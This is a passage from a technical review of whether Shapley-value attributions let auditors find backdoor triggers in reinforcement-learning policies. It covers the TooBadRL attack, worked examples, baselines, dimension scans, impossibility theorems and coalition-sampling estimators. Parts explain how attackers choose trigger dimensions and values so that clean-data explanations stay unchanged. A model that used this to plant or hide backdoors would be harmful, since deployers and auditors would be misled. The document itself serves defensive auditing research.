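| | Score | 0.9833 | 0.9723 | 0.9697 |

A trigger that uses one dimension is enough, and it scores slightly better than wider triggers. The advantage comes mostly from normal performance, since the wider triggers had a higher attack success rate in three of the four tasks. But this comparison is weak evidence about the ranking, because the wider triggers also include the top dimension. Only the test of one dimension at a time is relevant to whether rank matters.

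The exact scores may be unreliable. For the same attack on Acrobot with PPO, another table in the paper gives 0.9459 instead of 0.9994. That table also lists an average attack success rate of 0.83 for Half Cheetah, although the three figures average 0.73. Errors of this size could explain the gaps of about 0.01 between columns, but not the difference between scores near 1 and scores below 0.2.

TooBadRL also had the best average score in all nine tasks in a comparison with five other attacks. These scores are only limited evidence for the ranking, because TooBadRL also tunes the trigger's timing and value. Its lead over the next best attack was largest in Hopper (0.8220 to 0.6158) and small in Pendulum (0.8046 to 0.8029) and Half Cheetah (0.7235 to 0.7190).

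### Ranking a finished policy

The evidence so far suggests that an influential dimension of a clean policy is a good place for an attacker to put a trigger. It does not follow that an influential dimension of a finished policy probably carries a trigger, which is what an auditor would need to infer. A policy relies on some dimensions more than others whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a policy without a backdoor that controls a group of air compressors. Its state contains the air pressure, a forecast and the current level of each compressor. With 1,024 background states and 120 explained states, pressure consistently had the highest global importance, followed by the first value of the forecast. A compressor controller should depend on pressure, so an auditor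 who treated the top rank as a sign of a backdoor would have wrongly flagged the sensor the policy needs most.

Pressure is also the dimension where an attacker following TooBadRL would put the trigger. It would then rank first in both the clean policy and the backdoored one, so its rank would not help to tell them apart.

The example policy from the earlier sections shows that the numbers themselves can be identical. Suppose the four combinations of high and low $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally common among the clean states, and the baseline has both low. When $s_1$ is high its Shapley value is 0.3, and when $s_2$ is high its value is 0.1; otherwise the values are zero. The global importances are

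$$I_1 = 0.15, \qquad I_2 = 0.05, \qquad I_3 = I_4 = 0 .$$

The ranking puts $s_1$ first, but the trigger is in $s_4$, which ties for last with the dimension that the policy ignores.

Now suppose the attacker had followed TooBadRL and put the trigger in $s_1$ instead, as a value that never occurs in normal use. The importances on clean states would still be 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, and they would be the same with no backdoor at all. An auditor who suspects $s_1$ therefore can't tell from the ranking whether the suspicion is correct.

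This happens because every hybrid state takes its values from a clean state or a clean baseline. If the trigger is one foreign value, no hybrid state contains it, and the Shapley values depend only on the policy's output at hybrid states. A real backdoored policy will not match its clean counterpart exactly, but if the probability of the explained action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two policies in every hybrid state, each marginal contribution differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. The same bound applies to the Shapley values, which average the contributions, and to the global importances.

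A backdoor could still change the ranking. Training a policy to react to an extreme pressure reading might also make it somewhat more sensitive to ordinary pressure readings, which would raise that dimension's importance even in clean states. To test this, one could rank the same policy before and after implanting the backdoor, and compare any change with the change from an equal amount of clean training. Li and colleagues call their ranking valuable for defence research as well as for attacks, but they never test it as a detector, and their experiments on defences test other methods.

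Even if the mark turned out to be real, someone who has bought one policy has only the ranking after training. To judge whether pressure is more important than it should be, they would also need clean policies for the same task, and the importances in those policies would have to agree fairly closely in size as well as order.

The choice of which output to explain can distort such a comparison. In the compressor study, the Shapley values explain the sum of the policy's outputs. If the policy responded to a reading by turning one compressor up and another down by the same amount, the sum would not change and the reading's Shapley value would be zero. An attacker's target action could have this form, so ranking the dimensions separately for each output is safer.

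### Dimensions at the bottom

The example policy also shows that a search for triggers can't safely skip dimensions with low importance. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) further shows that a dimension's Shapley value can be zero in every state that occurs, even though the output clearly depends on that dimension. This result is for marginal sampling, which fills in absent dimensions with values from recorded states, whereas TooBadRL uses a fixed mean baseline.

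Their counterexample is a function on a ring of points, but an invented case with two dimensions, each taking two values, is enough to show how the cancellation works. Both dimensions are low in half of the recorded states and high in the other half.

| First dimension | Second dimension | Output | Occurs in the records | Value of first dimension, recorded states | Value of first dimension, shuffled states |
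|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.2 | Yes | 0 | −0.075 |
| Low | High | 0.9 | No | – | 0.075 |
| High | Low | 0.5 | No | – | 0.075 |
| High | High | 0.6 | Yes | 0 | −0.075 |

When both dimensions are low, the expected output with neither known is 0.40, the average over the records. Adding the first dimension to this empty coalition raises the output to 0.55, while adding it after the second dimension lowers the output from 0.35 to 0.20. These two contributions cancel, and they also cancel when both dimensions are high. The first dimension's global importance is therefore zero, even though changing it while the other dimension stays fixed always changes the output by 0.3.

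As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the recorded data separately before computing anything. Each dimension keeps its recorded values, but they are now combined at random, so states such as low–high appear among the explained states. In the table, shuffling raises the first dimension's importance from 0 to 0.075. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a dimension whose Shapley value is zero at every such combination has no effect on the output at any of them.

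They prove a bound for values that are small but not zero. Suppose the policy's output lies between 0 and 1, there are $n$ dimensions, and $I_i \leq \varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution. Then some function that ignores dimension $i$ matches the policy on that distribution with a mean squared error below $n^2\varepsilon$. They extend the result, with an added error term, to KernelSHAP, the most popular estimation method, even where its estimates are far from the true Shapley values.

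The theorem adds information only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4n^2)$, because a function that always returns 1/2 ignores every dimension and its mean squared error is never more than 1/4. That threshold is about 0.016 for the four dimensions of CartPole and about 0.0004 for the 24 dimensions of BipedalWalker. The theorem would therefore not justify discarding a BipedalWalker dimension with an importance of 0.01, even though that value would look negligible on a bar chart.

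Shuffling also can't create new values, only new combinations of existing ones. This limit matters more for backdoors than for the scientific uses Bhattacharjee and colleagues have in mind. Shuffled data can contain a trigger that combines ordinary readings, like the one Ashcraft and Karra describe for Breakout, but if the trigger needs three readings that each occur in 1% of states, only about one shuffled state in a million will contain it. Shuffled clean states will never contain a cart position of −4.8. The cart-position dimension may therefore be safe to discard as an input to prediction on those states, but it can still carry the trigger.

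### When the ranking narrows the search

The ranking becomes useful if the auditor already has good reason to believe that the policy has a backdoor and that the attacker chose the trigger's dimensions by their influence. A leaked attack script or another compromised policy from the same supplier could provide such a reason. The ranking then helps the auditor decide where to look for the trigger first.

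In BipedalWalker, an auditor with no information about the trigger's position has a 1 in 24 chance of picking the right dimension first. If the auditor gives the top-ranked dimension a 70% chance, based on what is known about the attacker, then starting there is about 17 times as likely to be right as a random pick. The auditor still has to find a value that activates the backdoor, but can search along one dimension instead of 24.

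A figure of 70% already allows for some change in the ranking. The attacker ranked an earlier version of the policy with a different sample of states, and the order can change when two dimensions have similar importance. In the compressor study, the compressor levels and some forecast values overlapped in importance in the more complex configurations. Searching the top few dimensions is therefore sensible. An attacker who expects this search may also choose a somewhat lower-ranked dimension and accept a slightly less reliable trigger.

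Other attackers do the opposite and hide triggers in the parts of the input to which the policy is least sensitive. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one such attack, with success rates near 100% across 12 Atari games. An auditor who checked dimensions from most to least influential would reach such a trigger last.

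## Which states and baselines can expose a trigger

An auditor could search all 24 dimensions of BipedalWalker and still find nothing if no hybrid state contains the trigger. The trigger's values can come only from the explained state or the baseline, so the choice of states and baselines matters more than the number of coalitions or the order of the search.

### Policies that agree on every hybrid state

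Suppose a clean policy $\pi$ and a backdoored policy $\pi^\dagger$ give the same action probabilities at every hybrid state that an auditor queries. Then anything the auditor computes from the queries and answers is the same for both policies, including the Shapley estimates, their averages and their maxima. This holds even if the auditor uses each answer to choose the next query, because identical answers lead to identical queries. If the method picks coalitions at random, the estimates are equal for the same random draws.

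Suppose that the two policies differ only where one dimension has the trigger value $t$. If neither the explained states nor the baseline has $t$ in that dimension, no hybrid does, and the two policies' records are identical. In CartPole, 10,000 clean states and a clean baseline give 160,000 hybrids, none with a cart position of −4.8. Computing all 16 coalitions exactly instead of sampling them doesn't change this, and neither does a removal rule that takes replacement values from clean records.

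A trained network will usually respond to a range of readings around $t$, so the auditor doesn't need to test that exact value. But at least one explained state or baseline must contain a reading in that range. A trigger that needs several readings at once doesn't have to appear whole in any single state or baseline, because hybrids mix values from two states and can combine the readings by chance.

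Conditional sampling, which fills in absent dimensions with values that plausibly accompany the known ones, has a stricter version of the same limit. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that this method gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data. The paper counts this as an advantage, because a model's reliance on gender then can't be hidden by changing its behavior on unrealistic inputs. But an auditor with clean data can't use these explanations to tell a stealthy backdoored policy from a clean one, because the two policies agree on those data.

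### How averages dilute a few triggered states

Logs from real use may contain triggered states, but global importance can still hide them because it averages over all the explained states.

As before, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be high half the time, independently, and let the baseline be a state where both are low and $s_4$ is ordinary. On clean states, the average Shapley values are 0.15 for $s_1$, 0.05 for $s_2$ and 0 for $s_4$. The trigger halves the Shapley values of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so they average 0.075 and 0.025 over triggered states. The Shapley values in every triggered state sum to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so $s_4$ averages $0.8 - 0.075 - 0.025 = 0.70$.

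If a fraction $q$ of the explained states are triggered, the global importances are

$$I_1 = 0.15 - 0.075q, \qquad I_2 = 0.05 - 0.025q, \qquad I_4 = 0.70q .$$

Dimension $s_4$ overtakes $s_2$ when $0.70q > 0.05 - 0.025q$, or $q > 2/29$, about 7%. It overtakes $s_1$ and ranks first when $0.70q > 0.15 - 0.075q$, or $q > 6/31$, about 19%. If an attacker uses the trigger in one step of each 500-step episode, $q$ is 0.2% and the importance of $s_4$ is 0.0014, about a hundredth of that of $s_1$.

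In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call averages of local attributions "makeshift" global attributions and note that local methods were never designed to describe a model's overall behaviour. Averages are especially poor at revealing a backdoor, because it has a large effect in very few states.

The individual values keep information that is lost in the average. In the example, $s_4$ gets between 0.60 and 0.80 in every triggered state, while no dimension gets more than 0.30 in a clean one. Ranking dimensions by their largest absolute value would therefore put $s_4$ first if the sample contained even one triggered state. If 1% of the logged states are triggered, a random sample of 300 contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Ranking by the average would put $s_4$ first only if at least about 58 of the 300 states were triggered.

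One bad estimate or one unusual state can easily distort a maximum Shapley value. In a real task, the pole's angle may also have a Shapley value of 0.8 when the pole is about to fall. A better sign of a trigger is a dimension that has almost no influence in most states and a great deal in a few. At $q = 1\%$, the largest value for $s_4$ is more than 100 times its average, while for $s_1$ the ratio is about 2. Harmless dimensions can also show this pattern. For example, a bump sensor on a mobile robot should be irrelevant until the robot hits something, and should then determine what the robot does.

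Clustering uses all the values from each state together. The auditor treats the vector $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$ for each state as a point and looks for groups. The example policy has four possible vectors on clean states and four on triggered ones:

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Clean state | Triggered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.80) |
| High | Low | (0.30, 0, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0, 0, 0.65) |
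| Low | High | (0, 0.10, 0, 0) | (0, 0.05, 0, 0.75) |
| High | High | (0.30, 0.10, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.05, 0, 0.60) |

Clean vectors are at most 0.32 apart and triggered vectors at most 0.26, but every clean vector is at least 0.62 from every triggered one. A clustering method should therefore separate the two groups, however small the triggered group is, as long as the method doesn't discard small groups as noise. The auditor then has a short list of states to inspect. Raising $q$ before averaging also avoids dilution, and the defence SHINE does this by first selecting suspicious time steps.

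All of these methods need at least one triggered state in the log. If there is none, the auditor has to supply the trigger value, for example in the baseline.

### When the baseline contains the trigger

Now suppose the baseline has $s_1$ and $s_2$ low and $s_4 = t$. If the explained state is also triggered, every hybrid has $s_4 = t$, so the policy pushes right with probability 1 in all of them. Every Shapley value is therefore zero, including that of $s_4$, even though the trigger fully determines the action.

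At the clean state with $s_1$ and $s_2$ high, the result is very different. The probability is 1 at the baseline and 0.6 at the explained state, so the Shapley values must sum to −0.4. The probability stays at 1 until $s_4$ joins with its ordinary value. It then falls to 0.2, plus 0.3 if $s_1$ has already joined and 0.1 if $s_2$ has. Each has joined before $s_4$ in half of the orders, and so

$$\phi_4 = 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) - 1 = -0.60 .$$

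The other values are 0.15 for $s_1$ and 0.05 for $s_2$. All the values match those at the triggered state with a clean baseline, except that $\phi_4$ has the opposite sign. Averaged over all the clean states, $s_4$ has a global importance of 0.70, compared with 0.075 for $s_1$. Averaging does not dilute the importance of $s_4$, because the explanation of every state now contrasts an ordinary reading with the trigger.

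The literature on baselines mostly treats this sensitivity as a defect. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists zeros, averages and random values among the baselines in use, and warns that the choice heavily influences the result and that a neutral value may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that replacing a zero baseline with a mean or median can fundamentally change the attributions for tabular data. An auditor needs a baseline that contains the trigger rather than a neutral one, but does not know what the trigger is.

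Averages are poor candidates for exposing a trigger because they hide rare values. Suppose 1% of the cart positions in a log are −4.8 and the rest average zero. The mean baseline of Li and colleagues would then have a cart position of −0.048, which is an ordinary reading.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) discusses a related blind spot, in which a feature that equals its baseline value never gets credit. One remedy is the maximum distance baseline, which replaces a reading with the allowed value farthest from it. In CartPole, where the position sensor runs from −4.8 to 4.8, this would happen to expose the backdoor of Ma and colleagues, because the farthest allowed position is −4.8 whenever the cart is right of centre. When the cart is left of centre, the baseline is 4.8, so an auditor would need states of both kinds to test both ends of the range. The method would never test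 a trigger in the middle of the range, and a velocity with no fixed limits has no farthest value to use as a baseline.

Another remedy is to use many baselines, but averaging the results brings the dilution back. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), Shapley values computed with a distribution of replacements can be split into single-reference games, each with one fixed baseline. The overall Shapley value is the average over these games. Suppose that 99 reference states are clean and the hundredth is the triggered baseline above. At the clean state with $s_1$ and $s_2$ high, $s_4$ gets 0 in 99 games and −0.60 in one, for an average of −0.006. An auditor who looks at the 100 games separately will see the −0.60.

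An auditor could next sweep the baseline. For a set of clean states, the auditor sets one baseline entry to a candidate value, computes that dimension's Shapley value in every state, and repeats this for other values and dimensions. A large Shapley value for one candidate and small ones for its neighbours would mark a possible trigger. However, this is a search for trigger values, and such a search doesn't require Shapley values.

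### Scanning one dimension at a time

The simplest such search replaces one reading in a clean state and compares the action probabilities before and after. In the example policy, when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are high, setting $s_4$ to $t$ raises the probability of pushing right from 0.6 to 1. The auditor does not need to know the target action, because one policy call returns the probabilities of all actions.

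For a policy with 24 dimensions, 100 candidate values per dimension and 200 clean states, the scan takes

$$24 \times 100 \times 200 = 480{,}000$$

policy calls, plus 200 for the unaltered states. If the auditor computes a Shapley value with 1,000 coalitions for each of those settings, the total is 480 million. Hybrids that keep the real reading of the dimension under test don't depend on the candidate value, so storing their outputs would save about half. At a million calls per second, the scan takes half a second and the full sweep eight minutes. At a thousand per second, which might be realistic for a policy behind a remote interface, the scan takes eight minutes and the sweep more than five days.

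With the candidate value in the baseline, the scan measures the contribution that dimension $j$ makes when every other dimension has already joined. This contribution is one term in the Shapley value, with a weight of $1/n$, or 1/24 here. The remaining weight goes to hybrids in which some of the other dimensions also have their baseline values.

The extra calls thus show how the candidate value acts in other contexts, which can matter when the clean action hides the trigger's effect. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 1 when $s_1$ is high or $s_4 = t$, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. In a state with high $s_1$, inserting $t$ during the scan changes nothing. If the baseline has low $s_1$ and $s_4 = t$, the Shapley value of $s_4$ in the same state is −0.4, because half of the orders restore $s_4$ while $s_1$ is still low. But the scan would reveal a jump of 0.8 in any clean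 state where $s_1$ is low. An auditor with 200 varied states probably has such a state, so Shapley values have only a small advantage for a trigger in a single dimension.

The scan could use the same budget in other ways. With 480 million calls, it could try 100,000 values per dimension instead of 100, and so find a trigger that works only within 0.001% of the sensor's range. With 552 million calls, it could try every combination of 100 values per dimension for all 276 pairs of dimensions.

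Computing Shapley values takes fewer calls if every dimension of the baseline holds a candidate value at once. The attribution then shows which of the 24 candidates is responsible for a change in the action. This method needs 100 baselines instead of 2,400, and 20 million calls. That is still about 40 times as many calls as the scan needs, and most of the hybrids contain several extreme readings, to which even a clean policy may respond strangely.

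Strange responses also complicate the plain scan. A clean CartPole policy that has learned to bring the cart back to the centre might well push right when the position reads −4.8, since the cart would be far to the left. The backdoor of Ma and colleagues produces the same action at the same reading, so a change of action at an extreme value is only a reason to look further.

The attack of Li and colleagues makes this ambiguity more likely. Before implanting the backdoor, they choose the trigger's dimension with Shapley values, then choose its value by a search much like the scan. They place candidate values in an average state and follow the gradient toward the one that most increases the probability of the target action, within the limits of the environment. The chosen value therefore already makes the untampered policy more likely to take the target action, so scans of the clean and backdoored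 policies may identify the same value.

However, the scan gives the auditor a specific dimension, value and action to test, so the auditor can estimate an attack success rate for each candidate. A strong backdoor should produce the same action whatever the pole is doing, whereas a policy that is only steering back to the centre should still react when the pole is falling the other way. The auditor can also hold the reading at the candidate value in a simulator to see whether the return collapses. Even if it does, poor training remains a possible cause.

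### An impossibility theorem and the replies to it

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader limit on what attributions can reveal. They consider a user who wants to answer a yes-or-no question about a model, for instance whether the output rises when one input increases slightly from its present value. A test looks at the attributions and answers yes with some probability. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a no among all the models for which no is correct. Under the theorem's assumptions,

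$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1 .$$

A user who ignores the model and answers yes with a fixed probability gets a sum of 1, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than guessing.

Two of the assumptions are that the attribution method is linear and that it is complete, meaning that it satisfies the efficiency axiom. Shapley values meet both conditions. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the explained input and another way farther away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily. Finally, some of the baselines must lie outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about.

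A policy that uses only one dimension shows why the theorem holds. Write its output as $g(s_j)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that any complete method that gives unused inputs zero must then return

$$\phi_j = g(s_j) - g(b_j),$$

with zero for all the other dimensions. Let $g$ be 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 at the explained state. The attribution is 0.4 whether $g$ goes on rising beyond the explained state or turns sharply downward, so no test based on it can tell which. If only linear functions were possible, two points would fix the slope and the attribution would answer the question. That is why the theorem needs a rich class of models.

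An audit must determine whether the policy has a backdoor. The identical-hybrids argument gives a clean policy and a backdoored one with the same attributions. A test that flags one with probability $p$ must flag the other with the same probability, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. This version of the argument doesn't require completeness or linearity, and it applies to any method that queries only clean hybrids, including a scan restricted to recorded clean values.

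The theorem also limits what an auditor can learn from a state that does contain the trigger. A Shapley value of 0.60 for $s_4$ proves that changing $s_4$ matters in at least one hybrid. It does not show whether the policy responds to $t$ alone or to every reading above some level, as it might to an ordinary sensor. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can fail to answer this kind of question, which concerns the policy's behaviour near the explained state. The auditor can answer it directly by trying other values of $s_4$.

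Attributions may still be useful for typical policies, since the theorem covers only the worst case. Training might leave traces of a backdoor in the policy's responses to clean states, and the proof does not rule this out. But relying on such traces is risky, because an attacker chooses the backdoored policy and has every reason to choose one near the worst case. SHAP also did little better than random guessing in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. They obtained the correct answers for those experiments with a one-dimensional scan, varying one feature and observing the output. They recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, since this simple approach can do better than a complex attribution method.

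Several later papers respond to the theorem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau read it as a consequence of assumptions that are too general, and they argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep linearity but give up completeness, and they build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. For two inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one version gives the first input the value

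$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(s_1, y)\, dy ,$$

the average output when the first input keeps its real value and the other takes every possible value. This resembles a scan in which the auditor holds one reading fixed and averages over the rest. For a triggered state it would work well, since fixing the trigger dimension at $t$ gives an average of 1. In a clean state that dimension has an ordinary value, and the averages for the other inputs include $t$ only as a tiny part of its range. Giving up completeness therefore leaves the blind spot in place.

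*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that linear attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, whereas the result from Bilodeau and colleagues needs complicated functions. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. Groups could suit a trigger patch that covers many pixels, but they don't help with a single foreign value that no hybrid contains.

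*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output at the explained input leaves possible. With marginal sampling, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. A SHAP explanation depends only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the explained input. A deep tree can change its predictions on any finite sample without changing the explanation, using tiny regions that avoid all those points and offsetting the change in the average elsewhere. A backdoor with a narrow trigger is much like one of these regions.

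Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations has the same weakness, so collecting Shapley values from thousands of clean states does not overcome it. This is consistent with the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues that small average SHAP values on shuffled data justify discarding a dimension, because their guarantee concerns the average error over the shuffled distribution, which can be small even if the policy behaves badly in a very rare state. Günther and colleagues study what an explanation rules out with certainty and leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. An auditor could use such conclusions about common states, but a backdoor is designed to activate only in rare ones.

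They also suggest a way forward, which is to supply the explanation together with a guarantee that the model is simple or stable. For a trigger search, the most useful guarantee is a limit on how fast the policy's output can change. Suppose that the probability of an action changes by at most $L$ per unit of a sensor reading, and that the scan tries values a distance $\Delta$ apart. Every possible reading is then within $\Delta/2$ of one that the scan tries. If the trigger raises the probability by 0.8, the scan must find a rise of at least

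$$0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\Delta .$$

For the CartPole position, 100 evenly spaced values from −4.8 to 4.8 are about 0.097 apart, so the scan would detect a rise of at least 0.4 if $L$ is at most about 8. An auditor who has the network's weights can calculate an upper bound on $L$, but for a deep network that bound may be far too high to be useful. Without a usable bound, the auditor can't rule out a trigger that lies between two scanned values.

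## Coalition sampling and triggers spread over several dimensions

Computing exact Shapley values for a policy with $D$ input dimensions requires the policy's output at all $2^D$ hybrid states. BipedalWalker has 24 dimensions, so explaining one state takes 16,777,216 policy calls. At a million calls per second, that is about 17 seconds, so an auditor with a fast local copy could explain 200 states exactly in about an hour. With 40 dimensions, a single state would take almost 13 days. In TrojAI's lava worlds, the agent sees a seven-by-seven block of squares with three numbers for each square, which makes 147 dimensions and about $10^{44}$ hybrid states.

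An auditor has to sample coalitions for larger policies, as Li and colleagues do with 100 to 10,000 per state. Sampling makes attribution only a little less accurate when the trigger is in one dimension, but much less accurate when the trigger requires many readings at once.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. The auditor draws a random order of the dimensions, starts from the baseline, and restores the dimensions to their real values one at a time in that order. After each step, the auditor runs the policy and credits the change in output to the dimension just restored. Each dimension's estimate is its average credit over $m$ random orders.

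All orders share the same first and last state, so each needs only $D-1$ new policy calls. For 24 dimensions, 100 orders take 2,302 calls. The credits in every order add up to the total change in probability, and a dimension that has no effect on the policy's output gets exactly zero. If a dimension's credit has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across orders, the standard error of its estimate from $m$ orders is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$.

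Following each sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the triggered state worked through earlier, the order $s_1, s_2, s_4$ gave these dimensions credits of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the reverse order gave the same dimensions 0, 0 and 0.8. The averages are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.60, which are the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one order and its reverse always give the exact values if the coalition value is a sum of terms that each involve at most two dimensions. The example policy meets this condition because the trigger interacts with $s_1$ and with $s_2$, but never with both in the same term.

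### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP gets the values by regression. It approximates the coalition value with a linear formula, in which each dimension adds a fixed amount $\phi_i$ whenever it is present. The best amounts minimise

$$\sum_{C \neq \emptyset, N} w(C)\Big[v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},$$

subject to the constraint that all the $\phi_i$ add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, and $w$ is the Shapley kernel, which gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With four dimensions, each coalition of one or three has a weight of 1/4, and each coalition of two has a weight of 1/8.

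If the sum covers every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even when the linear formula fits badly. In the triggered state of the example policy, the Shapley values without the unused $s_3$ are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.60. With these values, the formula is off by 0.05 to 0.20 on each of the six coalitions in the sum, but no other values with the same total give a smaller weighted error.

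In practice the auditor samples coalitions with probability proportional to $w$, runs the policy on the corresponding hybrids, and solves the regression with equal weights on the sampled coalitions. With 24 dimensions, about 28% of the draws have exactly one dimension present or exactly one absent. Each policy call contributes to the estimates for all dimensions. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size and derive a formula for its standard deviation. In a four-player example, the formula was accurate with 256 sampled coalitions, so an auditor can attach a standard error to each value.

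Unlike permutation sampling, the sampled regression generally gives a small non-zero value to a dimension the policy ignores. Global importance averages absolute values, so these errors do not cancel across states. If the errors are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, an ignored dimension gets an importance of about $0.8\sigma$, and explaining more states does not reduce it.

KernelSHAP also benefits from pairing, here by sampling each coalition together with its complement, the dimensions left out of it. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Rearranging the definition of the Shapley value gives

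$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \ni i} w_{|C|-1}\,\big[v(C) - v(N\setminus C)\big],$$

with the weights $w_k$ from the original definition. Only the difference between a coalition and its complement matters, and pairing measures that difference directly. Anything that a coalition and its complement have in common drops out.

### How a joint trigger divides the credit

Suppose a trigger works only when $k$ particular dimensions all have their trigger values, and every other dimension is at its baseline. The probability of pushing right is 1 when all $k$ trigger values are present and 0.2 otherwise. In whatever order the dimensions are added, the first $k-1$ of these $k$ change nothing and the last raises the probability by 0.8. Each is last in $1/k$ of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $0.8/k$, which is 0.4 for two dimensions and 0.08 for ten.

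Under permutation sampling, a trigger dimension's credit is 0.8 with probability $1/k$ and otherwise zero, which gives a standard error of

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\frac{1}{m}} .$$

The relative error is $\sqrt{(k-1)/m}$. With 100 orders, it is zero for a trigger of one dimension, 10% for two and 30% for ten. With only 10 orders, each dimension of a ten-dimension trigger has a 35% chance of never coming last, which would make its estimate zero.

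Even without sampling error, ordinary dimensions can outrank a joint trigger. As before, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are high in the explained state and low in the baseline. Dimension $s_1$ adds 0.3 unless all $k$ trigger dimensions have joined before it, which happens in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore $0.3k/(k+1)$, and that of $s_2$ is $0.1k/(k+1)$. The trigger dimensions share the rest of the 0.8.

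| Trigger dimensions | Each one's value, all others at baseline | Standard error, 100 orders | Each one's value, $s_1$ and $s_2$ high | Value of $s_1$ in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.038 | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.273 |
| 30 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.290 |

The trigger dimensions still rank above $s_1$ when there are two of them, but not when there are three. With ten, even the minor dimension $s_2$, at 0.091, has twice the value of any trigger dimension. One-dimensional triggers are therefore still easy to detect with sampling, while those spread over many dimensions rank among the ordinary ones. Sampling more orders doesn't fix this, because it can remove only the sampling error.

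Triggers that span this many dimensions are realistic. For TrojAI's tests on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, Reese and colleagues ranked 135 features with a gradient-based form of SHAP and built triggers from as few as the top 3 features and as many as the top 30.

Pairing each order with its reverse helps most when the trigger spans few dimensions. If a trigger has two dimensions and everything else is at baseline, each trigger dimension comes after the other in one of the two orders, so the estimate is exact. For a ten-dimension trigger, using 50 orders and their reverses reduces the standard error only from 0.024 to 0.023.

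An auditor who already has a triggered state can find a joint trigger with much less computation. Replacing any one of the ten readings with its baseline value switches the backdoor off, so a test with 24 hybrids shows an effect of up to 0.8 for each of them. Inserting one reading at a time into the baseline finds a trigger for which any single reading is enough. The first test uses the coalitions with one dimension absent, and the second uses those with one present. The standard SHAP software evaluates all coalitions of a given size when its budget allows, so its raw outputs may already show which readings form the trigger, even though averaging obscures this.

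Both tests fail if the backdoor needs, for example, any five of the ten readings. Removing one leaves nine, which still trigger it, and inserting one is not enough. Each reading still has a Shapley value of 0.08, because the fifth reading to join always switches the backdoor on, and each reading is equally often the fifth. A neural network may well respond to part of a patch like this, which is the strongest reason to make the extra calls that Shapley values need.

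### Estimators with error guarantees

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace KernelSHAP's sampling rule with sampling in proportion to leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression matters to the solution. They prove that a coalition's score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, which makes this sampling easy. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size between 1 and $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size and its complement.

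For this method they prove that a number of policy calls of order

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, to bring the regression's squared error within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The error in the Shapley values then satisfies

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \leq \varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 ,$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ measures how badly a linear formula fits the coalition values, even with the exact Shapley values as its coefficients.

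The regression fits joint triggers poorly. For a policy with 24 dimensions, with those outside the trigger at baseline, $\gamma$ is 0 for a trigger in one dimension, about 1.1 for two and about 33 for ten. For the same guaranteed relative accuracy, the second term of the bound is therefore about 30 times as large for ten dimensions as for two. In experiments, Musco and Witter also found that all the regression-based methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ grew.

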